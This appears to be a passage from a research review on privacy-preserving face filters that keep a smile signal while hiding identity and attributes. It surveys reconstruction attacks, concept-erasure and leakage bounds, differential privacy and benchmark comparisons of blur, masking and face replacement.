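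These averages are probably too high, because one of the four programs, MobileFace, is easy to fool. In one test it accepted 67% of the portraits from an older attack, while the other three accepted less than 1%. Han and colleagues' attack was still very successful against ArcFace, one of those three, which accepted 58% to 79% of the portraits from the privacy systems.

Han and colleagues also attacked vectors with an extra layer of scrambling. ArcFace accepted 15.4% of the portraits for two scrambling methods, PolyProtect and SlerpFace, and 71.6% for a third, MLP-Hash. MLP-Hash is supposed to use different random settings for each user, but the test used the same ones for everyone, which probably made the attack easier. When the attacker had less than a third of an unscrambled vector, ArcFace still accepted 32.5% of the portraits.

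These success rates don't apply to a smile filter. A recognition vector must contain about 20 bits of identity information to single out one person among a million, and it would be useless without that information. A smile vector can lose it and still show whether the person is smiling, which takes at most one bit. The attacker also has a ready-made generator for recognition vectors. Given a smile vector with little identity information, such a generator might produce a different person's smiling face.

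A vector can still reveal a person's identity when the task doesn't require it. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to classify gender, but the resulting vectors could also be used to identify one person in three.

### Attacks since 2025

Newer attacks need less data and less time. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes an early method that runs a separate search for each victim, looking for a picture whose features match the stolen ones. A reversal model only has to be trained once. The attack in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), which worked on five families of image network, learns from a small number of pictures paired with their vectors and then rebuilds each new picture in a single step. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) notes that exact recovery is impossible because networks usually lose information as they process a picture, but that an ordinary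 vision model can still analyse the rebuilt picture for new purposes.

Those attacks target general image networks. For filters trained to keep one signal and hide another, the closest recent evidence comes from the reverse of the smile problem, keeping identity while hiding gender. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) retested ten earlier methods that alter face-recognition vectors, alongside their own. They trained four kinds of attacker on each method's output and reported the result of the most successful one. Guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time.

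Two of the earlier methods, INLP and SensitiveNets, did not bring the best attacker's accuracy below 92% at any setting. A third, LEACE, removes whatever a linear classifier could use. A linear attacker scored 48.0% against it, but a neural network scored 96.0%, about the same as on untouched vectors. Öztürk and colleagues also trained a variant of their own filter to check whether a simulated attacker's failure can be trusted. The classifier used in training scored at most 51.8%, but a new one scored at least 62.2%.

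*MIRAGE* (2026) filters recordings of moving skeletons, which reduce a person to a set of joints, so that software can recognise the action but not the person. A retrained attacker identified the person in 43.4% of the filtered recordings, down from 75.4% of the originals, while action recognition fell from 89.1% to 83.9%. The paper describes this as reduced leakage rather than anonymisation. A rival method that replaces each person's body with someone else's cut identification to 12.2%, but also cut action recognition to 55.4%.

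Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could make attacks easier because they don't need labelled faces or training on the filter's output. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) reviews studies in which such models inferred private attributes from ordinary images. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) uses one to attack altered video. The model labels the person's gender, age group, hair and clothing in the original video and then in the altered one, and the researchers check whether the labels match more often than chance.

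Nobody appears to have published such a test on a filter that keeps only a smile. De-censoring and diffusion-based reconstruction also seem untried on smile filters. The nearest direct test is still by Chen and colleagues, who used fresh classifiers against six older smile-and-age filters. If a vision-language model failed against a smile filter, that would be weak evidence of privacy unless someone had first trained the model on filtered pictures.

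### How builders have responded

Some filter designers now train against stronger simulated attackers. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) trains a network to predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces while hiding which of 10,177 people each picture shows. The training puts extra weight on making the attacker confuse each person with the 16 most similar people. This is meant to stop the filter from raising the attacker's uncertainty without removing much identifying information.

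A newly trained classifier identified the right person 75.1% of the time without any protection, 6.1% with ordinary even-odds training, and 0.7% with the new method. Attribute accuracy stayed at about 90%. A classifier roughly twice as large as the simulated attacker reached 0.9%. These results are much better than Song and Shmatikov's, but the larger classifier was still about 90 times as accurate as guessing among 10,177 equally common people, which would be right 0.01% of the time. That difference could matter if the attacker has a short list of candidates.

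Klein and Nabi accept that no test can guarantee privacy against every attacker. They also trained a version to predict smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute, but scored it on whether its predictions were fair to men and women, which doesn't show whether someone could recover gender from its vectors.

TEMPER's training addresses two of the ways a filter can defeat its simulated attacker. The filter can change where gender cues appear in its output, so Öztürk and colleagues store its earlier outputs and continue to train the attacker on them. The filter can also obscure gender cues by making all its outputs nearly identical, so the researchers rescale every number to the same spread before it reaches the attacker.

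With these changes, the best attacker guessed gender with at most 52.5% accuracy, while the filtered vectors still matched 82.4% of pairs showing the same person. The best earlier method matched 76.7% at the same level of privacy. Adding further attackers raised leakage by at most 3.5%. The protection does not cover people whose gender the attacker already has on record, because the attacker can use the vectors to identify them and look it up. A smile filter can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to preserve identity.

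Other builders send less data, for example by transmitting only the largest numbers in a vector and their positions. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) found in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* that this reduced the leak far less than it reduced the amount of data. The positions alone were enough to rebuild recognisable pictures. With 95% of the numbers removed and the values of the rest withheld, an attacker could still re-identify people new to the attacker at 44 times the chance rate. The positions took up less than a third of a bit for each number in the original vector. The same risk applies to the mask outlines in the face filter by Gupta and colleagues.

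Adding random noise is the oldest of these responses. *From Split to Share* (2025) argues that simple noise no longer protects feature vectors, because modern reversal models can work around it. That paper proposes a competing defence, so its assessment may be too pessimistic, but Mireshghallah and colleagues, who built Cloak, also warned that noise alone doesn't remove features and might let them leak. Cloak therefore also overwrites parts of the image with constants. Noise can still help when training decides how much to add and where. The information-theoretic filter that held up best against de-censoring draws its output at random.

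Filter designers also choose which attacks to test their filters against. *InfoDecom* (2025) evaluates a defence on a network that predicts whether people labelled a CelebA face attractive. It measures privacy by the pixel error of reconstructed images and by how much they look like the originals. A filter could do well on both measures and still let a classifier infer gender from the filtered data.

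## What can be proved about hiding everything except the task

A proof can cover every possible attacker, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was poor. What can be proved depends on how much the filter has to hide. In principle, a filter can perfectly hide one named attribute, such as gender, sometimes without reducing smile accuracy. If it has to hide everything except the smile, it faces a limit that no training method can avoid, although the resulting leaks may do very little harm.

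### How often any attacker must be wrong

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a minimum error rate for anyone who tries to read a two-way attribute from a filter's output. Let H be the average uncertainty about the attribute that remains after the attacker has seen the output. It is measured in bits, from 0 when the output gives the attribute away to 1 when the odds are still even. Then

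attacker's error rate ≥ H ÷ (2 log₂(6 ÷ H))

If half the faces belong to women and the filter hides gender perfectly, H is 1 and the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 1 ÷ 5.17, or about 19%. The true error rate is 50%, because the attacker can only guess.

The bound is loose because of the last step in its proof. The earlier steps show that the error rate is at least p, where p is the number between 0 and ½ that solves

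−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = H

For H = 1 the solution is 50%, as it should be. The equation has no simple solution in general, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a formula that is easier to use but gives a lower number. A tester can solve the equation numerically instead. At H = 0.9, the equation guarantees an error rate of at least 32%, while the simple formula guarantees only 16%.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows H. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead used the log loss of the attacker they had trained, and acknowledged that training might not find the best one. An attacker's loss is never below H but can be far above it. If the simulated attacker's loss is 1 bit, the formula gives a minimum error of 19%, even if a better attacker would be wrong only 5% of the time. Using a trained attacker's loss therefore gives an estimate, not a guarantee. The proof also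 assumes that the attacker has no other information about the person's gender, such as a name on the account.

### What hiding gender costs

If a filter hides gender perfectly, a smile classifier that uses the filter's output must label men and women as smiling at the same rate. If women in fact smile more often, some of those labels must be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues turned this into a second bound. They measure how much the two groups' smile rates differ by the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if one group always smiles and the other never does. The attacker's advantage, a, is the share of women that the best attacker labels "woman" minus the share of men it labels "woman". As long as a is no larger than d²,

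smile error among women + smile error among men ≥ ½ (d − √a)²

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men smile. The Jensen-Shannon distance d between the two smile distributions is then 0.17. If the filter hides gender perfectly, the error rates in detecting smiles for women and men must add up to at least 1.5 percentage points.

Simple arithmetic gives a much higher minimum. If the classifier reports smiles for 50% of each group, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the women and 10% of the men. Other reporting rates shift the errors from one group to the other, but the total never falls below 20 points. In general,

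smile error among women + smile error among men ≥ difference in smile rates − a

Allowing an attacker an advantage of 20 points eliminates the loss in smile accuracy. A perfectly accurate smile answer gives an attacker the same advantage, so the entire loss comes from suppressing what the smile label alone reveals.

If men and women smile equally often, a filter that sends only the correct answer reveals nothing about gender. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) reports a similar experimental result, in which data remained somewhat useful even when it leaked nothing about a chosen secret. The paper attributes this to the secret being only loosely correlated with the task.

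This loss of accuracy depends on the dataset, and a builder can estimate it from the labels alone, before training anything. Zhao and colleagues' task was to identify gender in UTKFace pictures. One gender made up 54% of people aged 35 or under but 36% of older people. If a filter perfectly hid which age group a person was in, any gender classifier using its output would be wrong at least 9% of the time, averaged over the two groups. If the filter instead hid whether a person was White, the minimum average error would be under 2%, because that gender made up 46% of White people and 49% of everyone else.

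### Erasing one attribute and keeping the rest

More recent proofs come mostly from work on "concept erasure", which removes an attribute from feature vectors, usually those of language models. The proof for LEACE, which Öztürk and colleagues defeated with a neural network, covers only linear classifiers. The newer work aims for guarantees against any kind of attacker.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information a filter can keep if it removes an attribute perfectly. The limit is the amount of information about the input that remains unknown once the attribute is known. In some cases, the paper's method reaches this limit by grouping inputs by their value of the attribute and mapping every group onto the same set of outputs, so that each output is equally common in all groups.

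A filter can reach that limit and still lose the smile. Suppose the only possible pictures are a smiling woman, an unsmiling woman, a smiling man and an unsmiling man, and again 60% of women and 40% of men smile. The filter outputs A for smiling women and unsmiling men, and B for the other two. Since 60% of each gender gets A, the output gives no information about gender, and it keeps as much information about the picture as the limit allows. But with equal numbers of men and women, half the people with A are smiling, and so are half of those with B, so the recipient learns nothing about the smile. Concept erasure is designed for cases where nobody has chosen a task yet, so a smile filter needs a separate requirement to keep the smile.

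The method also requires knowing how common each input is in each group. The researchers knew this for their artificial data but had to estimate it for real text, and estimating it for photographs would probably be much harder.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proved that two conditions together are enough for perfect erasure. The output must be statistically independent of the attribute, so that no attacker can read the attribute from it. A second network must also be able to rebuild the original vector from the output and the attribute, which means the filter has lost nothing else.

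The proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that the attribute is unrelated to everything else in the input. Faces violate this assumption because attributes such as lipstick and gender are correlated. In a simulation, small violations did little harm. They also note that training on limited data may not achieve the two conditions, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a particular trained filter.

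A finite test can't fully establish independence either, because in a limited sample a complicated enough function can appear to link two unrelated sets of numbers. To avoid such false alarms, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) assume in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that any real dependence is smooth, without abrupt jumps between similar vectors. Their measure could therefore miss a very irregular pattern. Their method hid gender in text features better than earlier methods did, and it lost less task accuracy when the features came from more capable language models.

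### Defining "nothing but the answer"

A filter that hides gender perfectly may still reveal age, race or identity. Stadler and colleagues asked whether a filter could hide every attribute at once, including those nobody had thought of.

Any proof first needs a definition of the goal, which is hard to give. For example, the attribute "smiling, or born on 29 February" is different from the smile label, but anyone who knows the label can guess the attribute almost perfectly. A rule against revealing anything other than the label would therefore forbid revealing the label itself.

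Their definition allows label-only leakage and limits only what the filter's output adds to it. For every attribute S,

accuracy at guessing S from the label and the output ÷ accuracy at guessing S from the label alone ≤ 2^γ

where γ is a leakage budget in bits. With γ = 0, the output adds nothing. Stadler and colleagues call this the least-privilege principle, after a rule in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its job.

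A filter with γ = 0 can still do harm, because the label itself may reveal something sensitive. In LFWA+, a public collection of 13,143 labelled faces, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, which was enough for an attacker who knew only the attractiveness label to guess gender better than chance. Someone who agrees to an attractiveness rating may not expect to reveal their gender. Stadler and colleagues point out that no provider could list every attribute that a label reveals.

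### The theorem

The theorem assumes that every picture has some chance of receiving each label. People disagree about faint smiles, and a labeller may occasionally click the wrong button even for a broad grin. Stadler and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for subjective labels such as smiling.

They measure how useful an output is for the task by

utility = log₂(task accuracy using the output ÷ chance rate)

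Under this assumption, no filter can have a utility greater than its leakage budget γ, whatever its training method or network design.

Suppose half the people in the data are smiling, and a classifier can detect smiles from the filter's output with 90% accuracy. The utility is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. An attacker who has both the label and the output must then be able to guess some attribute at least 1.8 times as well as one who has only the label. The output of a filter with γ = 0 could not depend on the picture.

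The proof uses a measure called maximal leakage, from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can improve anyone's chance of guessing anything about the input. To calculate the factor, find the picture most likely to produce each possible output, note that probability, and add up the results:

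largest factor = sum over all outputs of the highest probability that any picture produces that output

If a filter ignores the picture, each output has the same probability for every picture. These probabilities add up to 1, so the output doesn't help the attacker. If a filter always sends one output for smiling faces and another for the rest, each output has probability 1 for its own group of faces, and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

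For an attacker who already knows the label, the sum includes only pictures that could have that label. Stadler and colleagues assume that no label rules out any picture, so knowing the label reduces neither the sum nor the largest factor. If the label "smiling" did rule out every unsmiling face, only one of the two outputs would remain possible and the sum would fall to 1.

The label is also one of the things an attacker could guess from the output, so the largest factor is at least the improvement in guessing the label, which is 1.8 in the example.

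### The leak may be harmless

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it may be one that nobody cares about. Suppose a phone sends one bit, "smile" or "no smile", and a human labeller disagrees with it on a random 10% of pictures of each kind. Each labelled picture then gets a code, which is 10 if the phone and the labeller disagree and a random number from 1 to 9 if they agree.

All ten codes are equally common, whatever the label, so someone who knows only the label can guess the code correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also has the phone's bit can see when the two disagree, which happens for 10% of pictures, and then knows that the code is 10. For the other 90%, they have a one-in-nine chance of guessing the code, which adds another 10 percentage points. The bit therefore doubles their accuracy to 20%, more than the theorem requires, even though they have learned only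 whether the labeller disagreed with the phone.

The theorem covers attributes like this code, which depend on both the picture and the labeller's choice. A person's age or identity does not depend on the labeller's random slips. In this example, the phone's bit can improve a guess about such a trait by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, because the label matches the bit 90% of the time.

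So even a phone that sends only its best guess about the smile violates the strict condition, and so does one that sends a long feature vector from which software can determine the person's name. The theorem sets a minimum for the worst leak, and a particular filter may leak only that much or far more.

The result also doesn't hold if the picture fully determines the label. An app company could define the label as a particular program's output for the photograph. The phone could then run that program and send its output, which would be perfectly accurate and reveal nothing beyond the label.

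In the coding example, the phone would still send the same bit, but the measured leak would fall from a factor of 2 to none, only because the definition of a correct answer had changed. If the program wrongly reports more smiles for women, its answers still help an attacker guess gender, but this now counts as label-only leakage. A company could therefore satisfy the condition without making anyone safer.

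Stadler and colleagues suggest that a narrower definition of leakage might allow a better trade-off, such as one that counts only attributes a computer can recognise efficiently. This would exclude some contrived attributes but also weaken the promise to leak nothing else. No one appears to have published a direct reply to the theorem by late 2026. The newer proofs about erasure deal with one chosen attribute at a time.

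### Twelve attributes of a face

Stadler and colleagues trained networks on LFWA+ to see whether ordinary attributes leak. They chose 12 attributes and used each in turn as the task, with the others as the attacker's targets. The attacker had labels for a fifth of the faces and trained a classifier of 50 decision trees on the networks' feature vectors.

For every task, the vector leaked more bits about at least one other attribute than it provided about the task, even after subtracting what the task label alone would leak. For the smile network, that attribute was the label "White". A network trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to detect heavy makeup revealed pale skin.

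The researchers then retrained each network against a simulated attacker to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but in every case they found another whose leak exceeded the network's utility.

These results are more worrying than the theorem because people care about race and gender. But the theorem doesn't explain them, since it would hold even if the only leak were about labelling errors. A more likely explanation is the overlearning that Song and Shmatikov measured. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for discarding details that the task doesn't need, and the retraining rewarded discarding only one attribute. A filter that sent much less data might hide all 12 attributes better without contradicting the theorem.

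### The one-bit limit

Limiting the size of the output limits how much it can reveal about anything. If the phone sends one bit, an attacker can plan at most two different guesses, one for each value of the bit. The chance of being right is at most the sum of the chances that each guess was right before seeing the bit, and neither chance can exceed that of the best guess without it. One bit can therefore at most double the chance of guessing anything correctly, and n bits can multiply it by at most 2ⁿ.

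This limit doesn't depend on training data, a list of attributes or the attacker's skill. Issa and colleagues proved that it holds even if the attacker decides what to guess after seeing the output.

Releasing only one bit protects identity well when there are many candidates. Among 1,000 equally likely people, the attacker's chance of naming the right one rises from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. For an evenly split attribute such as gender, doubling the chance could take it from 50% to 100%, so the limit gives no protection. A bit meant to indicate a smile could encode gender instead. A tester can check for this by counting how often men and women get each value, which is much easier than testing a long vector.

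Repeated answers raise the limit quickly. Ten bits allow a factor of 1,024, and 20 bits a factor of more than a million. The actual leak is usually far smaller, because successive answers are often the same and a smile may reveal little about who someone is. But a log with 30 answers a second contains 1,800 bits a minute and records the timing of facial movement, which can identify people. A daily count between 0 and 100 has only 101 possible values, so it can leak at most 6.7 bits a day.

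The limit is also an average over everyone. Suppose a filter usually sends a blank picture but, one time in 1,000, sends the person's name. With 1,000 equally likely people, the attacker's overall success rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, which is within the doubling that one bit allows. Yet the filter completely exposes anyone whose name it sends. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) mentions a later measure, pointwise maximal leakage, that assesses each output separately. Staab and colleagues list the choice between average and worst-case risk as an open question for data minimisation.

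### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy is a stricter guarantee that covers every output, however rare. In the form that Stadler and colleagues use, any output is at most 2^ε times as likely for one picture as for any other. When ε is small, no single output can be strong evidence about which picture the phone took.

For a smile bit, the phone can do this by randomly flipping the answer some of the time. The table assumes that half the people are smiling and that the phone's answer is always correct before any flip.

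| Chance of a flip | Smile accuracy | Largest gain for any guess | Largest likelihood ratio (2^ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2 times | no limit |
| 10% | 90% | 1.8 times | 9 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.5 times | 3 |
| 33% | 67% | 1.33 times | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 1 |

Without flips, the bit fails the test completely, because a smiling face can never produce "no smile". Even so, seeing the bit can at most double the chance of guessing anything correctly.

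Stadler and colleagues proved that a filter with local differential privacy at level ε also satisfies their least-privilege condition with γ = ε. They concluded that the least-privilege approach can't protect privacy with less loss of accuracy than differential privacy. The proof doesn't establish this, because although the same upper limit on accuracy applies to both, a filter may be able to reach it under one definition but not the other. When both γ and ε are one bit, the least-privilege condition allows the phone to send its unflipped answer, whereas differential privacy requires it to flip at least a third of its answers. However, differential privacy limits the risk to each person for every possible output, while the least-privilege condition limits only the average risk. Stadler and colleagues describe their measure as the weaker of the two.

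Random flips give less protection if the phone answers the same question repeatedly. With a 10% chance of a flip, a majority vote over three separate answers about the same picture is right 97% of the time, and the largest likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 729. The phone can avoid this by deciding once whether to flip the answer for a picture and reusing the result.

Protecting a whole picture or feature vector in this way takes much more noise, because it has to obscure the difference between any two faces. In tests on faces and census records, Zhao and colleagues found that the noise either ruined accuracy on the task or left the sensitive attribute readable. Adversarially trained filters gave better results but had no comparable guarantee. Flipping a single bit reduces accuracy much less, but it leaves a human labeller with no picture to look at.

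## Measured comparisons with blurring, masking and face replacement

Someone who has to send a viewable picture can already blur the face, cover part of it or swap it for another. Most of these methods require no training on the task. A learned filter is worth building only if it hides more than these methods do at the same smile accuracy, or keeps the smile better at the same level of privacy.

### What each alteration does to a smile

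Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

weight ∝ e^(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

In a Gaussian blur with σ = 10 pixels, a pixel 10 places away counts about 61% as much as the central one, and a pixel 30 places away about 1%. As the blur gets stronger, small details such as the corners of the mouth disappear first, while the shape of the head and the hairline stay visible much longer. Pixelation replaces each square block of the picture with its average colour, so a smile stays visible as long as the blocks are small compared with the mouth. A bar over the eyes leaves the smile and most of the rest of the face visible.

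Averaging, usually called k-Same, merges a face with others that resemble it. In the original 2005 version, k people share a single average face, so a recogniser can identify the right person at most one time in k. The method also averages the smile, so if six of ten people in a group are smiling, all ten get the same faint smile. The guarantee also assumes only one picture of each person, which is rarely true of a phone app.

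Face replacement comes in two main kinds. DeepPrivacy, a program from 2019, cuts out the face and uses a neural network to fill the hole, based on the surroundings and seven reference points on the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. The network never receives the mouth, so the new face may or may not keep a smile. Other programs take the whole face as input and edit it, so they can copy the smile.

*FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) compares 17 methods on privacy and how well they preserve expression, under the same conditions. The first column of figures below gives the share of same-person pairs that a recogniser still matched when set to wrongly match 0.1% of different-person pairs. The second gives a classifier's accuracy at identifying which of seven expressions a face shows. Random guessing would score about 14% if all seven were equally common. CIAGAN and G²Face generate replacement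 faces, WeakenDiff uses an image generator to weaken the cues that recognisers rely on, and PGD adds near-invisible changes, much as Fawkes does.

| Alteration | Pairs still matched | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 70.5% |
| Blur, σ = 10 | 84.0% | 54.1% |
| Blur, σ = 20 | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Black mask | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| k-Same, five faces | 0.9% | 18.0% |
| CIAGAN | 2.1% | 29.0% |
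| G²Face | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| WeakenDiff | 39.3% | 65.4% |
| PGD | 88.4% | 69.9% |

Blur is poor at both preserving expression and hiding identity. At σ = 20 it removed most of the expression, yet the recogniser still matched more than half the pairs, and 94.6% on a second collection of faces. The methods in the table that brought matches below 5% all left expression accuracy below 30%.

Wei and colleagues used ready-made programs to match faces and classify expressions, and didn't retrain either on altered faces. Retraining would probably help the recogniser match more pairs and the classifier identify more expressions. On pixelated faces, the expression classifier scored about 15%, barely better than guessing. But the workers in Whitehill and Movellan's experiment picked out the smile in 94% of pairs when the unfiltered pictures were only 16 pixels wide. The classifier's low score may therefore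 be due more to its training than to what pixelation removes.

One result also suggests a software fault. With a similar person's face swapped in, recognisers matched 0.8% of pairs. Adding near-invisible changes to the swapped face raised matches to 43.5% and gender accuracy from 60.2% to 87.8%. Changes made only to the swapped face could not restore the original person's identity, so the final image probably contained some original pixels.

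### Reversing fifteen alterations

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022; final version 2024) tested whether a reversal model could undo 15 ways of altering a face. It used the 5,000 people with the most pictures in CelebA, about 27 pictures each. Pictures of 4,500 people were used to train the reversal model and pictures of another 300 to test it, while the remaining 200 supplied faces for the averaging methods. The attacker could run each alteration on ordinary photographs but didn't need to know how it worked.

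The researchers tried to identify the 300 people in three ways, using four face-recognition programs. They compared altered pictures with ordinary ones, altered pictures with other altered pictures, and restored pictures with ordinary ones. The reversal model at least partly undid 11 of the 15 alterations:

- an eye bar, blur, pixelation and random noise
- two ways of shuffling the picture, one by blocks and one by pixels
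- Fawkes, and a method that lays semi-transparent images over the face
- three methods that come with proofs of differential privacy.

The amount recovered varied widely by method. Recognisers did almost as well on faces that had been shuffled and then restored as on the originals, but restoration barely helped against one of the differential-privacy methods.

The other four alterations were two kinds of averaging and two kinds of face replacement, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. No recogniser identified more than 15% of people from the restored versions of these. That is low compared with the rest, but 15% would still be 45 times the chance rate of one in 300. The 15% limit also applies only to this attack, and recognisers did better against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN, one kind of averaging and the eye bar by comparing altered pictures with each other. Meeus and colleagues used the same method against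 the digital mask for patients.

Restoring an obscured face can make it harder for an attacker to recognise. Todt and colleagues suggest this happens because, when most of a face is missing, the model fills the gap with plausible features, and wrong features reduce a recogniser's accuracy more than missing ones do.

### Undoing and filling in

A reversal model can work in two ways, which Todt and colleagues call inversion and reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation itself and can be perfect. Reconstruction uses regularities in faces, such as a person's eyes usually being the same colour, to fill in what is missing, so it always leaves some error.

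The researchers used shuffled pictures to test whether the attack relied on inverting the transformation or on knowledge of faces. Each picture was 224 pixels wide and cut into 49 blocks, each 32 pixels wide. Most image networks combine only neighbouring pixels at each step, so they are poor at moving a block from one corner to another. The researchers' model restored the faces almost perfectly with an extra layer that connected every position to every other. Without that layer, the attack failed, as did Pix2Pix, a general image-translation network that an earlier study had used for the same purpose. Knowledge of faces could not have made up for the missing layer, so the attack on shuffled pictures relies on inversion.

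An eye bar can't be inverted, because it deletes the pixels under it. But the rest of the face still identifies the person, and the model can estimate the eyes from the area around them. Blur and pixelation average pixel values instead of deleting them, and the averages still differ from person to person.

The differential-privacy methods failed for another reason. One of them turns half the pixels grey, and its proof covers only pairs of pictures that differ in a single pixel. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the model filled in the grey ones and recovered the faces almost completely. The proof may well be correct, but it covers the value of a pixel rather than a person's identity. The guarantee discussed earlier for a randomly flipped smile bit is much stronger because it covers any two pictures.

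A model trained only on computer-generated faces worked nearly as well on real ones for most alterations, so the attacker doesn't need photographs resembling the victim's. But the training pictures do need to be altered in the same way as the victim's. A model trained to remove blur of one strength did worse on blur of another, and worse still when its training pictures had a different kind of alteration. This requirement gives little protection, because anyone who can run the app can use it to alter their own training pictures.

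The reversal model was deliberately simple and was trained to produce similar-looking pictures instead of correct identities, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The study also provides little evidence about smiles. Its 450 survey participants rated how natural the pictures looked, but a replacement face can look entirely natural with the wrong expression. DeepPrivacy was the only method that scored above average for naturalness and also resisted reversal. A separate computed score for preserved attributes combined emotion with sex, race and age.

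### Why crowds make privacy tools look good

In the companion study, Hanisch and colleagues trace many weak evaluations of privacy tools to the habit of borrowing data and procedures from face recognition. Face recognition researchers make tests harder by using poor photographs of thousands of people, many of them lookalikes, but all of these conditions make it easier to hide someone. A hard test for a privacy tool uses clear photographs of a few people who look very different from one another.

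In *SEBA*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) built this idea and the reversal attack into a software framework, which they tested on blur, eye bars and DeepPrivacy. They trained recognisers on altered pictures and tested them on the 100 people who were easiest to tell apart after alteration, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The strongest blurs and largest bars reduced the identification rate to below 40%, and in some cases below 30%. The rate was higher for DeepPrivacy's replacement faces. Reversing the alterations first gave lower identification rates than recognising the altered pictures directly.

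People could probably still be identified after their faces were replaced largely because their hair, head shape and background stayed the same. The test used the 100 most recognisable people, which makes it close to a worst case, so the rates don't describe an average user. But they do change the ranking. DeepPrivacy looked safer than blur in the reversal experiment, but here it looked less safe than blur strong enough to spread each pixel across much of the face, which would leave very little of a smile.

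### Replacement faces that keep the expression

Replacement programs that edit the original face are seriously vulnerable to reversal. In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to reverse each of several such programs. They used pairs of original and replaced faces, and rewarded each model for recovering both the person's identity and the look of the picture. They then tested whether five recognisers could find the right person in a collection of videos. The columns show the average success rate when the recognisers accept one stranger in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

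| Program | Found, 1 in 1,000 | Found, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G²Face | 100% | 89% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO without added noise | 97% | 77% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

Before the attack, recognisers had seldom linked the replaced faces to the originals. The identity was hidden but still in the picture.

HYDRO trains its generator to make the replaced face differ from the original, as measured by one fixed face recogniser, while preserving as much of the original picture as possible. The recogniser serves as a simulated attacker that never adapts. The generator can therefore meet both goals by leaving traces of the original that this recogniser misses but a newly trained network can learn to detect. Adversarially trained smile filters fail in much the same way.

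HYDRO, the program that Rosberg and colleagues propose, tries to destroy the traces by adding random noise after the replacement:

noisy picture = α × replaced face + s × random noise

where α and s set how much of the replaced face and how much noise go into the mix. A second network then removes the visible graininess in one step. A trace much fainter than the noise is lost. The second network also receives a feature vector of the original person's identity, but with the sign of every number reversed, which is meant to keep the true identity out of the result. Noise on its own cut the success rate to 4% at the looser setting, but it badly damaged the picture. The clean-up step restored the quality at the cost of a few more identifications.

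Rosberg and colleagues also argue that nobody could recover the replaced face as it was before the noise without knowing the exact noise. That is true of a perfect copy, but an attacker needs only enough detail to recognise someone. The experiment is better evidence than this argument, especially since the reversal model trained on HYDRO's finished pictures. But the experiment tested attacks on only one picture at a time, whereas a video supplies many frames with different noise. The attack also restored the faces before trying to recognise them, which was the weaker approach against replaced faces in both the *Fantômas* and SEBA experiments. The 8% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

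These results don't necessarily contradict *Fantômas*, where face replacement held up best, because the programs receive different inputs. DeepPrivacy fills a hole in the image and never receives the original face, so its output can't contain a trace of it. FIT, G²Face and FIVA start from the original. A program that never receives the mouth also can't copy a smile.

*Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (March 2026) modifies DeepPrivacy to better preserve expressions. It replaces DeepPrivacy's seven reference points with 68, which trace the mouth, eyes, eyebrows, nose and jaw. An emotion classifier assigned the same emotion to the original face and its replacement 75.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for DeepPrivacy and 72.0% for G²Face. The extra points alone raised DeepPrivacy's agreement to 72.4%.

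This is the closest alternative to a smile filter among face-replacement methods, and its pictures are suitable for human labelling, but a quarter of the emotion labels still changed. PASS, the filter that sends a stranger's photograph, kept smiles readable 92.2% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers several emotions and the second covers only smiling.

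The privacy evidence is weaker. The researchers used FaceNet to measure the similarity between the original and replacement faces, which averaged 0.21, against 0.19 for DeepPrivacy. G²Face scored 0.14, which is better than either by this measure, yet Rosberg and colleagues' reversal models recovered the right person from its faces at least 89% of the time, so low similarity doesn't show that an identity has been removed. The new method also gives an attacker more information about the original face than DeepPrivacy does, because the 68 points record the face's proportions and the final steps copy its shading and skin colour into the new picture.

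The researchers copy skin colour deliberately, so that data sets still represent the people in them. HYDRO is likewise designed to preserve gender and ethnicity. For someone who wants to reveal only a smile, these traits are leaks, so this kind of face replacement competes with a learned filter only when identity is the one thing to hide.

### Learned filters against redaction

To compare a learned filter with blur fairly, a tester would adjust both until they gave the same smile-detection accuracy, then train the same attack models on the output of each. None of the benchmark studies in this section does that, and *Fantômas* and SEBA include no filter trained to keep one task signal.

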